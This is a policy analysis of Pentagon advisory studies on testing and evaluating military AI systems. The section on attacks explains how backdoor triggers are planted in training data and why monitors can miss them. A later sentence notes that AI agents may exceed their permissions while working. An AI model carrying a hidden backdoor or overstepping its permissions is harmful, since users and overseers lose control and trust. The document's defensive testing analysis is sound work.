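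This appeals to testers because, by the earlier formula, they need 2,995 trials without a failure to check each component, but about three million to check the pair directly. They then have to show that the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli had objected to assuming this about separately written versions of a program. A network and a set of rules differ more than two networks do, but both will perform poorly if they depend on the same camera and its lens is muddy.

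Commercial tools could also speed up testing. One company cut the time to evaluate a model for Maven from months to hours. However, the tools measured only the accuracy of a model by itself, not what happened after engineers built it into a larger system.

### How much testing is enough?

The committee treated this as the central question and said the answer depends on context, including how urgently users need the system and what could go wrong with or without it. It wanted the Air Force to separate mission- and safety-critical systems from all others and test them much more rigorously. For each system, officials should establish who assesses each risk, who may accept it, and who is accountable if the system fails. Users would judge the AI against whatever they had before.

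For lower-risk systems, the committee favored "field to learn", in which users get a system after sufficient testing and their experience guides improvements, but it recommended leaning towards caution until the Air Force had more experience. For critical systems, it agreed with the Director's office that testers should run a small operational test before each substantial update, perhaps in a digital twin.

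The committee expected the amount of retesting to depend on how much an update changed, and expected later updates to usually need less. That is reasonable on average, but Maven's failed update came after a series of steady improvements. It is also hard to predict how much retraining will change a model.

A fixed, secret test set is an inexpensive way that testers could catch a bad update quickly, at least under the conditions in the test set. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 images right and the new one gets 870. If they were tested on different sets of images, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirty. Now suppose both versions are tested on the same images, and the new one fails on 50 that the old one got right and succeeds on 20 that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, those 70 changes would split at least that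 unevenly less than once in a thousand times.

The committee was inconsistent about how much models change on their own. The report's summary lists continuous learning, which keeps changing systems after they are fielded, among the main differences between AI and older equipment. But chapter 4 says that most current models "do not learn by themselves in the field", and that a typical neural network gives predictable outputs for given inputs. Chapter 4's description is more useful because most of the models that testers examine are frozen.

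### Attacks that testers cannot find

The National Academies committee defined AI corruption to include both deliberate attacks and accidents, such as fog distorting a sensor's input. It thought an enemy would most likely reach a model through ordinary weaknesses in networks and software, so it put conventional cyber defence first. Recommendation 5-2 would apply the Pentagon's "zero trust" strategy, under which a network checks every request for access, including those from inside the network.

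An enemy can carry out some attacks without breaking into a system, such as camouflaging a vehicle to fool a recogniser or putting misleading images online in the hope that developers will train on them. A backdoor attack is harder to detect. The attacker alters some training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern painted on a roof. A patch of 16 black or white squares has 65,536 possible patterns. If it can appear in 10,000 positions, testers would have to check about 655 million variants of a single image, and real triggers could be any size, shape or colour.

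The committee accepted that testing every trigger is impossible. It recommended monitoring the model in use and testing the monitor by deliberately making the model fail and checking that the monitor detects the failure. This could work for an attack that makes the model worse in general, but the monitor could miss a backdoor that hides one type of missile launcher on one day, because that might barely affect the model's average performance.

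In Finding 5-1, the committee concluded that published attacks require unrestricted access to a model and are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. This is too reassuring, because the committee itself discusses camouflage and attacks that work with limited access. In Finding 5-2, it was more cautious, noting that researchers mostly test defences on standard datasets, that the defences often reduce a model's ordinary performance, and that those designed for known attacks don't stop new ones. In Recommendation 5-1, it asked the Air Force to fund research on the trade-off between defence and ordinary performance in operational conditions.

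### Large models

The committee finished its work soon after ChatGPT made large language models famous. It discussed them as examples of foundation models, which developers train once on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Adapting one takes less development and testing than building a new model for each task, and an improvement to the base model can benefit every system that uses it.

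The National Academies pointed out that a fault in a base model can spread to the systems built on it. If ten Air Force systems share a base model that misreads a certain kind of image, all ten may fail at once. Testers may also be unable to tell whether a fault lies in the base model, the adaptation or the combination of the two. In 2023, the available test methods required a lot of human labour and, according to Finding 6-2, there were no metrics for how a large model affects the applications built on it.

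The committee hoped that future models would report how uncertain they are, and described a statistical method for this called conformal inference. In rough outline, testers of a vehicle recogniser run the model on about 1,000 labelled images and record how poorly it scored the correct answer each time. They then find the cut-off that covers 95 percent of those cases. For a new image, the system lists every type of vehicle within the cut-off. An analyst can work quickly if the list contains only "tank", but should look closely if it contains five types.

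Over many images, the list includes the right answer about 95 percent of the time. This guarantee holds only if the new images resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, although the committee said it requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed. New camouflage or a new sensor can invalidate the guarantee, so the method is least dependable in the conditions that worried the committee most.

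### From one service to the whole government

The committee's task concerned one test centre, but it said that the Air Force's shortcomings reflected the challenges of "the entire federal government". It judged the Air Force to be no further behind than most other government organisations.

The evidence only partly supports extending the committee's findings to the rest of the Pentagon. Finding 3-3 already covers the whole Pentagon, and it came from the office that would have written the missing guidance. The argument about handing a model to a unit that cannot maintain it also applies to any service with such units. But the committee did not survey the other services' testers, skills or data, so it is unclear whether they tested AI just as haphazardly. The Air Force may not have been typical. It had 80 of the 686 Pentagon AI projects that the auditors counted, or about 12 percent, while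 the Navy had 215. Of the Navy's projects, 38 used procurement money, compared with six of the Air Force's.

The National Academies went further in their closing chapter and called for the Air Force to reassess all its testing policies, for whole systems as well as their AI components. That makes sense for an aircraft or command network that will contain AI, since a faulty output can affect everything connected to it. But the committee gave no evidence that the existing process was failing for equipment without AI.

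The National Academies had better grounds for asking the Air Force to work out what AI testing would cost. The Chief Digital and AI Office had concluded in a study that the Pentagon had no evidence-based analysis comparing its AI test infrastructure with what its programmes needed.

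## What did research centres and the 2024 Defense Science Board study add?

The advisory boards and the Commission had mostly told the Pentagon to develop new ways of testing AI and left the details to others. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs three federally funded research and development centres, did some of that work. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that earlier studies, including the Defense Science Board's of 2012 and 2016, only partly dealt with how the Pentagon would certify that an autonomous system was safe and effective, while individual programmes were devising tests that might not suit other programmes. The paper proposed a framework to connect the studies with the programmes' work, and described it as a survey of problems and possible solutions, with detailed technical papers to follow.

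### Which systems need new tests?

Testers first have to know which systems contain AI, but programme offices do not reliably tell them. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI. None replied, although the Center itself had counted several hundred that did. Porter and colleagues accept that budgets or politics may have influenced the lack of replies, but they also blame the lack of agreed definitions.

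Their definition covers anything that makes decisions from information about its surroundings, within the constraints of a specific task. Taken literally, that includes a thermostat. An earlier paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses helps exclude such cases by explaining that traditional testing works well when only a few quantities describe the situations a system can face. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so a tester can try it at every degree, but nobody can test a system on every image that a camera might produce.

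A similar approach appeared five years later in *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. *Safe and Effective* recommends that the Pentagon list the characteristics that make a system hard to test and maintain, instead of relying on broad definitions or on reports from vendors and programme offices. Programmes that fit the list might get extra resources and oversight early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix. Programme managers might prefer to avoid the oversight, so someone outside the programme should probably decide whether it fits the list.

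### A test plan for a harbour patrol boat

Take a hypothetical unmanned boat that guards a harbour. It can follow approaching vessels, broadcast warnings and fire a machine gun. Porter and colleagues think the basic steps of test design stay the same for such a system. Testers identify its tasks, choose outcomes they can measure, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test cases that support conclusions about the rest. AI makes the standard techniques for these steps less effective. Applied to the boat, the framework would work roughly like this:

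1. Testers sort the boat's decisions into setting goals (which of two vessels matters more), judging the situation (whether a vessel is a fishing boat or an attacker) and choosing an action (follow, warn or fire). Each kind of decision needs its own measures.
2. They obtain a model of what drives these decisions, from the design, from recorded behaviour or from both. It might show that a warning depends on the other vessel's speed, distance and heading.
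3. They check the model against the boat's actual behaviour and decide whether it is accurate enough for their purpose.
4. They use the model to choose test cases and, when the boat does something wrong, to look for the cause.
5. The Navy fields the least risky capability first, under supervision. The boat might only follow vessels at first, while its software records when it would have warned or fired.
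6. Built-in recorders collect data from exercises and missions, and the Navy allows the boat to do more as the evidence improves.

The model of the boat's decisions is especially important, because without one testers can say little about cases they have not tried. In the earlier example, ten conditions with five settings each gave nearly ten million combinations. If only speed, distance and heading affect warnings, only 5³, or 125, combinations matter. But the model might be wrong, and glare on the water might matter too, so testers should also run trials in which they choose the other conditions at random. If the model correctly predicted what the boat did in 300 of these trials, testers could be 95 percent confident that it is wrong in fewer than 1 percent of such cases. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) later explained that it is hard to generalise from particular tests when AI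 models are opaque and sensitive to small changes in input.

Fielding in stages is meant for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues compare it to the training of junior doctors, who practise under supervision before working alone. Recording what the boat would have done is a form of shadow testing, which the Defense Science Board had suggested in 2016. But nearly all the vessels in a harbour are harmless, so the Navy would learn how often the boat would have fired on fishermen and very little about whether it would have stopped an attack. To find that out, the Navy would need exercises with people playing the attackers.

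The institute's most unusual proposal concerns enemies who learn. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure how quickly an adversary can find a new way to exploit the system and how quickly the Pentagon can respond. In a simple model, the enemy needs *d* days to find a trick, the Navy needs *r* days to counter it, and the enemy then starts again. The boat is vulnerable for this share of the time:

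r / (r + d)

If the enemy needs 30 days to learn how to defeat each version and the Navy needs 10 days to retrain, test and release the next, the boat is vulnerable a quarter of the time. If the Navy needs 60 days, the boat is vulnerable two-thirds of the time. The time the Navy takes to release a new version therefore affects how useful the boat is, even if every version passes its tests.

The earlier Institute for Defense Analyses paper also warned that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. For example, if each of 20 boats independently fails on 5 percent of days, an average of one fails each day, and all 20 will almost never fail on the same day. If a shared flaw disables all 20 on 5 percent of days, the average is still one a day, but no boats work on about 18 days a year. Testers who report only the average failure rate will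 miss this difference.

### What testers lose when they cannot see inside

Much of the framework requires access that testers may not have. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues observed in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. The company has the training and test data, which the Pentagon may have no right to see, and the Pentagon may have sensitive data that would improve the model but that it cannot share.

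Without the training data, testers cannot check whether the model was trained on their test images. If 300 of 1,000 test images were in the training set, and the model gets all of those right but only 85 percent of the others, it will score 89.5 percent overall. Testers also lose an efficient way to find gaps in the data. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) worked on one such method, combinatorial coverage, which measures how many combinations of conditions a dataset includes. A collection of 50,000 images might have plenty taken at dusk and plenty in snow, but none at dusk in snow. Testers who know this can test the model on that combination directly.

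Coverage can also guide the choice of tests, even without access to the training data. The same ten conditions, with five settings each, form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,125. Each trial covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. Those trials may still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions have particular settings.

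If testers cannot examine the model, they will also struggle to explain its failures. A recogniser may mistake a bus for a missile launcher because of mislabelled data, poor training or a faulty camera, and each needs a different fix. When the company updates the model, testers have little basis for judging how much it has changed or whether their old results still apply.

Separation has an advantage too. Project Maven's testers caught a bad update by using data the vendor had never received. It therefore makes sense to let testers see the training data but keep the final test data from developers. The Pentagon would have to write this access into contracts. Porter and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to obtain rights to the decision-making software and the data that software generates, because companies' proprietary claims had already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent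 systems worked. CNAS recommends contract terms that require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns, so that testers and users do not unknowingly receive "hidden AI".

### Combining the results of different tests

The separation also extends to the tests themselves. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different aims and work under different degrees of realism, so their results are hard to combine. Seif and colleagues proposed that testers build a single body of evidence from models and trials of different fidelity, or how accurately each represents the system and its surroundings. Freeman and colleagues worked on Bayesian methods for the same purpose, which start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and update it as new results arrive.

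One common technique gives earlier results less weight. For instance, a contractor might report 950 successes in 1,000 trials, while operational testers get 40 in 50. If each contractor trial counts as a fraction *a* of an operational trial, the combined success rate is approximately:

(950a + 40) / (1,000a + 50)

Counting all trials equally gives a success rate of 94 percent, counting the contractor's trials at a tenth gives 90 percent, and ignoring the contractor's trials gives 80 percent. Because the estimate depends heavily on *a*, testers have to justify their choice by comparing the test conditions. In this case they should hesitate to combine the results, because the two groups of trials probably measured performance under different conditions. A system with a true success rate of 95 percent would succeed in 40 or fewer of 50 trials less than one time in 5,000.

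At the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which brings together several universities, Freeman and colleagues did research for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. They reviewed the literature, met practitioners, and worked on test problems such as an AI flight controller for a drone. They found that academic papers rarely discuss the stages after a model has been tested by itself, when engineers build it into a larger system and operators use it. They produced a list of questions for each stage and a framework for assessing risk throughout a system's life, and recommended both as a basis for policy. They had not yet done case studies on actual Pentagon programmes, which they planned for the following year.

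The research groups had people in common. Laura Freeman led the 2023 project, co-wrote the 2024 paper, and served on the committee that reviewed the Institute for Defense Analyses' roadmap. Kristen Alexander, from the Director's office, co-sponsored the 2023 project and co-wrote the 2024 paper. The groups therefore had ample opportunity to learn from one another, though this does not make their findings wrong.

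### The Defense Science Board on speed

Congress directed the Defense Science Board to study testing more broadly, and AI takes up about six of the 61 main pages of its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). The board's task force held eleven meetings and heard from test organisations, laboratories and companies, including Lockheed Martin and SpaceX.

In its 2024 study, the Defense Science Board blamed much of the delay on what happens between tests. A weapon can meet its original requirements in developmental testing and then do badly in operational testing, because the enemy's equipment has improved since the programme set those requirements. Testers also lose time and information when one group finishes before the next begins. The Board wanted programmes to reassess threats continually and use each test result more than once.

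The 2024 Defense Science Board study did not recommend doing less testing. Several hypersonic weapon programmes had tried to save time by replacing gradual tests of components with full-scale tests of complete weapons, and most of those tests failed. The programmes then had to find out which of several new materials and controls was responsible.

Kessel Run, the team that developed software for the Air Force's Air Operations Center, was a better example of speed. It averaged one programme delivery a week and, across all its applications, one every 3.3 hours. Developmental and operational testers worked alongside the developers. The team sometimes released software before the testers had formally finished, then fixed the faults that users found. The software was not safety-critical, and the same practice would be hard to defend for a weapon's firing controls.

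Even there, operational testers often judged the software against old requirements that no longer matched what users wanted. The Board also found that no weapon programme was using the Pentagon's special software acquisition path, although its report elsewhere describes the Air Operations Center as a weapon system on that path. It concluded that tests tied to major milestones kept weapon programmes from getting the full benefit of frequent software releases.

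The recommendations most relevant to AI were:

| No. | Addressee | What the addressee should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Have the services design new programmes for automated testing and for reporting data after fielding |
| 3.2 | Developmental testing office, directed by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Issue guidance on automating developmental tests |
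| 3.3 | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Create a repository for data from training and operational units |
| 4.2 | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Separate safety-critical software from the rest, and use the software path for the rest |
| 5 | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Develop test methods alongside critical technologies |
| 6.3 | Test Resource Management Center | Speed up work on secure data sharing between contractors and both kinds of government testers |
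| 9.3 | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Define operational test requirements early |

The division in Recommendation 4.2 could save a lot of time, but learned components complicate it. The same recogniser might put symbols on a map and supply targets to a weapon. An update that seems minor to the map team could then change what the weapon does.

### Data, simulation and live trials

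The Defense Science Board saw simulation as essential but did not expect it to replace live testing. Under federal law, an assessment based entirely on computer models does not count as operational testing. Simulation can also cost more than live testing. For the trials in which the Navy set off explosions near the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, a simulated assessment would have cost about three times as much as the physical test.

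The Board's best example was the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits that run software from the real aircraft and face many more enemy systems than an outdoor range could provide. To check the simulator, testers fly missions in real aircraft, repeat them in the simulator and compare the results. Because the method relies on real flights, it provides less evidence about situations that nobody can reproduce outdoors, such as a large air battle against a modern enemy.

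The Board was also enthusiastic about using AI to test other systems. It described a scale from no AI to AI agents that do all the testing, and considered it increasingly important to move towards greater use of AI. Automated testers could try many more cases than people can, but they need testing too, because they might miss the same rare conditions as the systems they examine. The Board still wanted people to oversee automated tests of safety-critical systems.

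Physical ranges still needed repairs and new equipment. The Board counted about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects. Recent spending was slightly above $100 million a year, and at $100 million a year the backlog would take about 65 years to clear.

### One test office or two?

Congress had asked the Defense Science Board to consider putting oversight of all testing into a single office. The Board compared three arrangements. The Pentagon could keep the existing offices, put developmental and operational testing under a new director who reports to the Secretary of Defense, or move everything under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Board favored keeping the existing offices.

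The Board's main reason was that developmental testers have to work closely with a programme, while operational testers have to evaluate it independently. A single office could give more consistent guidance, but it might make programmes less open with developmental testers and would make operational testers less independent. The Board also doubted that any of the reorganisations would speed up testing.

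The 2024 Defense Science Board study cited a 2023 plan by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as evidence that separate offices could cooperate. Both relevant under secretaries and all three service secretaries had endorsed the plan in writing, but that is weak evidence of cooperation, and the Board gave no examples of tests that had become faster as a result. The task force's executive secretary came from the developmental testing office, and both offices under review supplied advisers. The argument for independent operational testing is still good, but Congress received it from a group that worked closely with officials whose offices might have been reorganised.

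### Had the Board revisited its 2016 advice?

The Board cited its 2018 study of software but not its 2016 study of autonomy, even though it again recommended continuous testing, more simulation and data collection after fielding. It did not explain what had happened to the earlier recommendations. Knowing why officials had not carried out the 2016 advice would have helped the Board write better advice in 2024.

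Still, some of the advice had improved. In 2024 the Defense Science Board assigned much of the work it had given to the whole testing community in 2016 to named officials, although it again set no budgets or deadlines. It also matched the tester's role to how quickly an AI system changes, rather than treating all learning software as a single problem. Testers can review each new version of a vehicle recogniser themselves, but for a bomb-suppression device they would mostly review the results of automated tests. For a system that adapts in real time, they have to check its limits in advance.

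For systems that learn quickly, the Board recommended limiting inputs and outputs and warning operators when the system meets something unlike its training data. Testing these safeguards is more manageable than predicting every response. For example, a jammer might be blocked from using a fixed list of frequencies. Testers could check that the block works whatever the learning software outputs, though this would not show how well the jammer works.

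The Board's discussion of trust was less convincing. It described some soldiers who believe a system is trustworthy but are unwilling to rely on it without controls, and others who doubt a system but rely on it anyway, perhaps because they have nothing better. It said training typically deals with both problems. Training may help the first group, but if the second group's doubts are justified, they need a better system.

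### Safety rules and shared tools

Wallin's report for CNAS came out in March 2025, seven months after the Board's. At its launch, Jack Shanahan warned that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to neglect testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Several of the report's recommendations were familiar, including shared simulation tools and early contact between developers, testers and operators, but its proposal to change test safety policies was more distinctive.

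Existing safety practice reflects long experience with crewed aircraft, but an uncrewed aircraft can be lost without anyone dying. If a safety review took an extra month and reduced the chance of a crash from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would save $8,000 on average for a $200,000 drone, which is probably less than the cost of keeping a test team waiting. The same review would clearly be worthwhile if there were a pilot on board. CNAS acknowledges that large uncrewed systems can still be expensive to lose, and a test range would also have to protect people on the ground.

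CNAS also wanted the offices responsible for AI ethics to turn their principles into measures that testers can use. A general instruction to be "equitable" is hard to test. For a hypothetical vehicle-recognition system, officials could require that the rate at which it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones differ by no more than two percentage points between regions. Testers could check whether the system met this target, although the target might miss other kinds of unfairness.

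### Machines that meet, and models that write

*Lessons in Learning*, a second report by Wallin that CNAS published in May 2025, examines how autonomous systems can cause trouble when they operate in the same place, even if each has been well tested. Pilots can use intuition, training and conversation to avoid one another, but developers have to program coordination into autonomous systems in advance, even when different companies make them. If the military has 20 types of system, they can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A company cannot test most of these combinations by itself because it does not have the other companies' products.

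Porter and colleagues had already proposed in 2020 that there be central responsibility for testing how systems interact, including with people, and a regular joint exercise where testers could compare simulated behaviour with real behaviour. These changes would also give someone a reason to test combinations of systems that no single programme covers.

Language models raise a different problem that gets little attention in these studies. None of the Defense Science Board's three AI examples was a language model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* partly addresses this gap. It finds that the Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and measures for comparing models.

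Open-ended work is harder to assess than image recognition. If a model summarises twenty intelligence reports, many different summaries may be acceptable, and a fluent one may leave out the only report that mattered. Testers need agreed rules for what counts as a serious omission, and enough practice that two of them usually reach the same verdict. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, and it may exceed its permissions on the way to a correct answer, so testers would have to examine the record of its actions as well as the result.

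## Which diagnoses recurred, and where did the studies disagree?

Advisory studies made the same complaints about Pentagon testing every few years. Sometimes advisers found the same fault independently, and sometimes one group had read or briefed another. The table covers four studies, by the Defense Science Board (2016), the Defense Innovation Board (2019), NSCAI (2021) and the National Academies (2023), and sorts their complaints into ten diagnoses.

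"Stated" means the study named a fault in existing practice. "Implied" means it described a need or asked for a remedy without claiming that current practice fell short. "Absent" means it did neither. Page numbers refer to the two boards' reports. The Commission's column cites the five numbered areas in its summary of Chapter 7, and F and R stand for the National Academies' findings and recommendations.

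| Diagnosis | Science Board, 2016 | Innovation Board, 2019 | Commission, 2021 | Academies, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ends at fielding | Stated, p. 18 | Implied, p. 37 | Implied, area 3 | Stated, summary |
| Developmental and operational testing are too separate | Stated, p. 30 | Implied, p. 66 | Absent | Stated, summary |
| Methods for learning systems are missing | Stated, pp. 30, 32 | Stated, p. 36 | Stated, area 3 | Stated, chapter 3 |
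| Simulation is weak | Stated, p. 30 | Implied, p. 66 | Implied, area 3 | Stated, R4-5 |
| Test data are scarce | Implied, p. 33 | Stated, p. 66 | Absent | Stated, R4-5 |
| Tools and ranges are inadequate | Implied, p. 31 | Stated, pp. 37, 70 | Implied, area 3 | Stated, summary |
| Testers lack AI skills | Implied, p. 37 | Stated, p. 70 | Absent | Stated, R4-7 |
| Metrics and standards are missing | Implied, p. 33 | Implied, p. 43 | Stated, area 3 | Stated, F3-2 |
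| Human-machine teams go untested | Implied, p. 17 | Stated, p. 37 | Stated, area 2 | Stated, F2-1 |
| Adversarial attack is undertested | Implied, p. 19 | Implied, pp. 37–38 | Implied, area 1 | Implied, R4-4 |

The table leaves out two studies that gave AI testing only a few pages. In 2012 the Defense Science Board's task force wanted better models, new test techniques and testers who understood AI. The board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) lists digital engineering, infrastructure, a trained workforce and oversight as requirements for better testing. Simulation, ranges and skills therefore still needed attention twelve years later.

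The only diagnosis that all four groups stated outright was that traditional testing is not enough for learning systems and that methods for testing them are missing. But they did not all mean the same systems. The Defense Science Board meant software that adapts with experience. The Defense Innovation Board focused mainly on continual learning but also wanted new techniques for frozen models. The Commission and the National Academies meant AI in general.

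The studies in the row on separate testing differ in a similar way. In 2016 the Defense Science Board complained that the line between developmental and operational testing was too strong, while the National Academies found no clear line between them for AI. Both can be true if the two offices stay separate while the work no longer divides neatly between them, which leaves testers with no rule for who does what.

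All the studies asked for red teams or stress testing, and implied that testers should do more to attack their own systems. But they argued mostly from what an enemy could do. The Defense Science Board, for example, warned that an enemy might "mis-train" a system that learns in use by showing it misleading situations. Such threats are a good reason to test systems against attack, but they do not show how much programmes already did this.

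The National Academies stated nine of the ten diagnoses and the Commission only three. Much of that gap arises because the National Academies committee spent more than a year on one service's testing, while the Commission's summary covers testing in a few paragraphs. An empty cell in the table is weak evidence that the authors saw no problem. For example, the table marks testers' lack of expertise in building testbeds as absent from the Commission's diagnoses in 2021, but the Commission's July 2020 memo had acknowledged that many testers lacked it.

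### Who had read or advised whom?

Some of the studies cited earlier ones. MITRE's 2019 assessment cited the 2016 study, whose panel had included two people from MITRE, Alfred Grasso and Mark Maybury. The National Academies quoted the Commission's recommendation for a framework and culture of continuous testing and wrote that their committee "echoes" it.

The Institute for Defense Analyses is a less visible link between the studies. David Chu of the institute sat on the 2016 panel. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board cited a framework for testing autonomy by the institute's David Tate and thanked his colleague David Sparrow. The National Academies opened their study by citing a later paper by Tate. Porter and colleagues, also at the institute, cited earlier work by Tate and Sparrow, as well as work by Greg Zacharias, who had served on the 2016 panel with Chu. The Defense Innovation Board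 had relied on one of Zacharias's briefings when it warned that adequate testing of layered AI systems might be impossible.

Several people took part in more than one study:

| Person | One role | Another role |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chaired the Defense Innovation Board until 2020 | Chaired the Commission |
| Robert Work | Briefed the 2016 panel as Deputy Secretary of Defense | Advised the Innovation Board; vice-chair of the Commission |
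| Steve Chien | Briefed the 2016 panel | Member of the Commission |
| Paul Nielsen | Co-chaired the 2016 panel | Advised the Innovation Board |
| Ashley Llorens | Member of the 2016 panel | Advised the Innovation Board |
| Paul Cohen | Briefed the 2016 panel | Advised the Innovation Board |
| Jack Shanahan | Ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had several tasks under the Innovation Board's recommendations | Member of the National Academies committee |

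The Innovation Board also consulted William Mark and Jason Matheny, who were also commissioners, so at least five of the fifteen commissioners had led, briefed or advised one of the two boards. The Commission, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses belonged to an informal working group that met monthly to help the Innovation Board with its principles.

These links are easy to overstate. The Innovation Board consulted people as varied as a campaigner against killer robots and an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and it noted that those it consulted did not necessarily endorse the result. The field was also small, so a panel on military AI that avoided everyone with a previous role would have lost much of the available expertise.

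Still, several sources gave almost the same diagnosis. The Innovation Board's 2019 appendix described a robust testing foundation that was not yet equipped for AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, former Under Secretary of Defense Michèle Flournoy told its webinar that the Pentagon's established test enterprise was not well suited to AI. Llorens was on her panel, and Richard Danzig, another of the Innovation Board's advisers, led the discussion. Shanahan told Air & Space Forces Magazine much the same. They may all be right, but their statements are not independent findings.

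### Does repetition count as confirmation?

A made-up example shows how much the links matter. Suppose a panel reports a certain fault 90 percent of the time when the fault is real and, because panels expect to find faults, 30 percent of the time when it is not. One report then triples the odds that the fault is real. Four independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, which would take someone from even odds to about 99 percent confidence.

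Now suppose that each of the three later panels has a 50 percent chance of simply repeating the first one. It would then report a real fault 95 percent of the time and an imaginary one 65 percent of the time. The four reports together multiply the odds by:

3 × (0.95 / 0.65)³ ≈ 9.4

That raises someone's confidence from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If the later panels always repeat the first, it rises only to 75 percent, as it would after a single report. Nobody knows how often panels repeat earlier ones, and the rate surely differs between diagnoses, so it is more useful to ask which panels brought new evidence.

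The diagnoses best supported by the studies are that tools, data and skills were inadequate, because two groups reached them using different methods on different parts of the Pentagon. MITRE looked at the central staff's programmes in 2019, and the National Academies committee later heard from Air Force officials and visited a base.

The evidence on simulation is weaker than the table suggests, because each study raised a different problem. In 2016 the Defense Science Board complained about outdated models, while the National Academies found too few simulators and the Board's 2024 study warned that simulation can cost more than live testing. All three may be correct, but the later two don't confirm that models become outdated. The Defense Science Board's *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024), written by a separate task force, emphasises the benefits of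 digital models when programmes use them properly, but this is little evidence of how often they do.

Agreement among the studies adds least to the claim that traditional testing cannot cover software that learns, because that claim rests mostly on an argument readers can check for themselves. If nobody can run ten million combinations on a test range, a fourth panel's agreement doesn't strengthen the argument.

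The questions put to the advisers also influenced their findings. The Air Force asked the committee to contrast Air Force testing methods with those of commercial industry, according to *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions*, the National Academies' proceedings of a June 2022 workshop. A comparison with software companies on software testing is likely to show that an air force is behind. Disagreement within this group is therefore more informative than further agreement. One example is the Defense Science Board's view in 2024 that existing testing was broadly adequate for a model that recognises major combat vehicles.

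The National Academies cite page 137 of the Commission's final report for the statement that traditional testing is "inefficient" at providing assurance. In its summary of the chapter, the Commission wrote "not sufficient", which is a different claim. The quotation also has "T&E" where the summary has "TEVV". Either the full report and the summary differ, or the National Academies committee changed the passage when copying it.

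The difference matters because automation could fix an inefficient test, which gives the right answer but takes too much time or money. An insufficient test can't give the answer however much time or money is spent on it. "Not sufficient" fits the Commission's argument better because the Commission then called for an entirely new type of testing, which would be unnecessary if the old type were only slow.

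### Are the methods missing or blocked?

The most important disagreement is about why the Pentagon could not test these systems well. In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote that the department's rigid test process was "in direct conflict with more advanced commercial development practices" that suited adaptive software better. On this view, good methods exist, but the Pentagon's rules and habits keep testers from using them. In September 2020 the Defense Innovation Board considered a resolution that, according to Nextgov, was based on the premise that nobody had proven methods for testing nondeterministic AI.

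The two accounts lead to different remedies:

- If methods are blocked, officials can do a lot by changing rules and contracts. They can bring operational testers in early, give them the developer's data and let programmes release small updates without a new test plan each time. Much of this could happen within a year or two and would cost little.
- If methods are missing, the same changes would mainly help programmes to field poorly tested systems sooner. The Pentagon would have to pay for research with no certain end date and, in the meantime, restrict what it fields to systems that testers can assess.

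A department that funds research when the real problem is its rules will collect papers that no programme can use, while one that only relaxes its rules may not discover that a method is missing until after an accident.

There is good evidence that existing methods of testing software faster were blocked. Kessel Run's weekly releases and Project Maven's quicker evaluations show that software could be tested faster than the standard system was designed for, yet the Defense Science Board found in 2024 that no weapon programme was using the special path for software.

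There is also good evidence that methods were missing, a problem better contracts would not fix. MITRE found that standard software tools could not validate a learned model, and the National Academies found that defences against known attacks did not stop new ones.

The 2016 study helps to reconcile the two accounts, because the Defense Science Board held both views. The Board said that the separation of testing conflicted with the "best known methods for managing the development of such software". This was a claim about how to organise the work, and it does not mean that companies know how to prove an adaptive system safe. Two pages later the Board wrote that "research is required" to judge whether learning systems are ready for soldiers to use.

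Tesla illustrates the same distinction, since one can admire how a company handles updates and still doubt how much its tests establish. In July 2020 the Commission used Tesla as its model for updating software safely. In September, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Missy Cummings used a self-driving Tesla to explain why AI is hard to test and described its specific vulnerabilities. Schmidt belonged to both bodies at the time.

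Suppose a drone's developers retrain its recogniser every week. A commercial-style pipeline could test each version overnight on 3,000 stored images, and a rule that required months of paperwork for each version would block a good test. But no pipeline can establish that those images resemble what the drone will meet after the enemy changes its camouflage. The blocked-methods account explains why the Pentagon was slow to run tests it already understood. Passing those tests would still leave important questions open, as the missing-methods account explains.

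For frozen models with narrow tasks, officials should remove the obstacles to testing before the research is done, because this costs little and frequent testing produces data that researchers need. The case for this order is much weaker for weapons that learn in use, because faster testing would produce results that nobody knows how to interpret.

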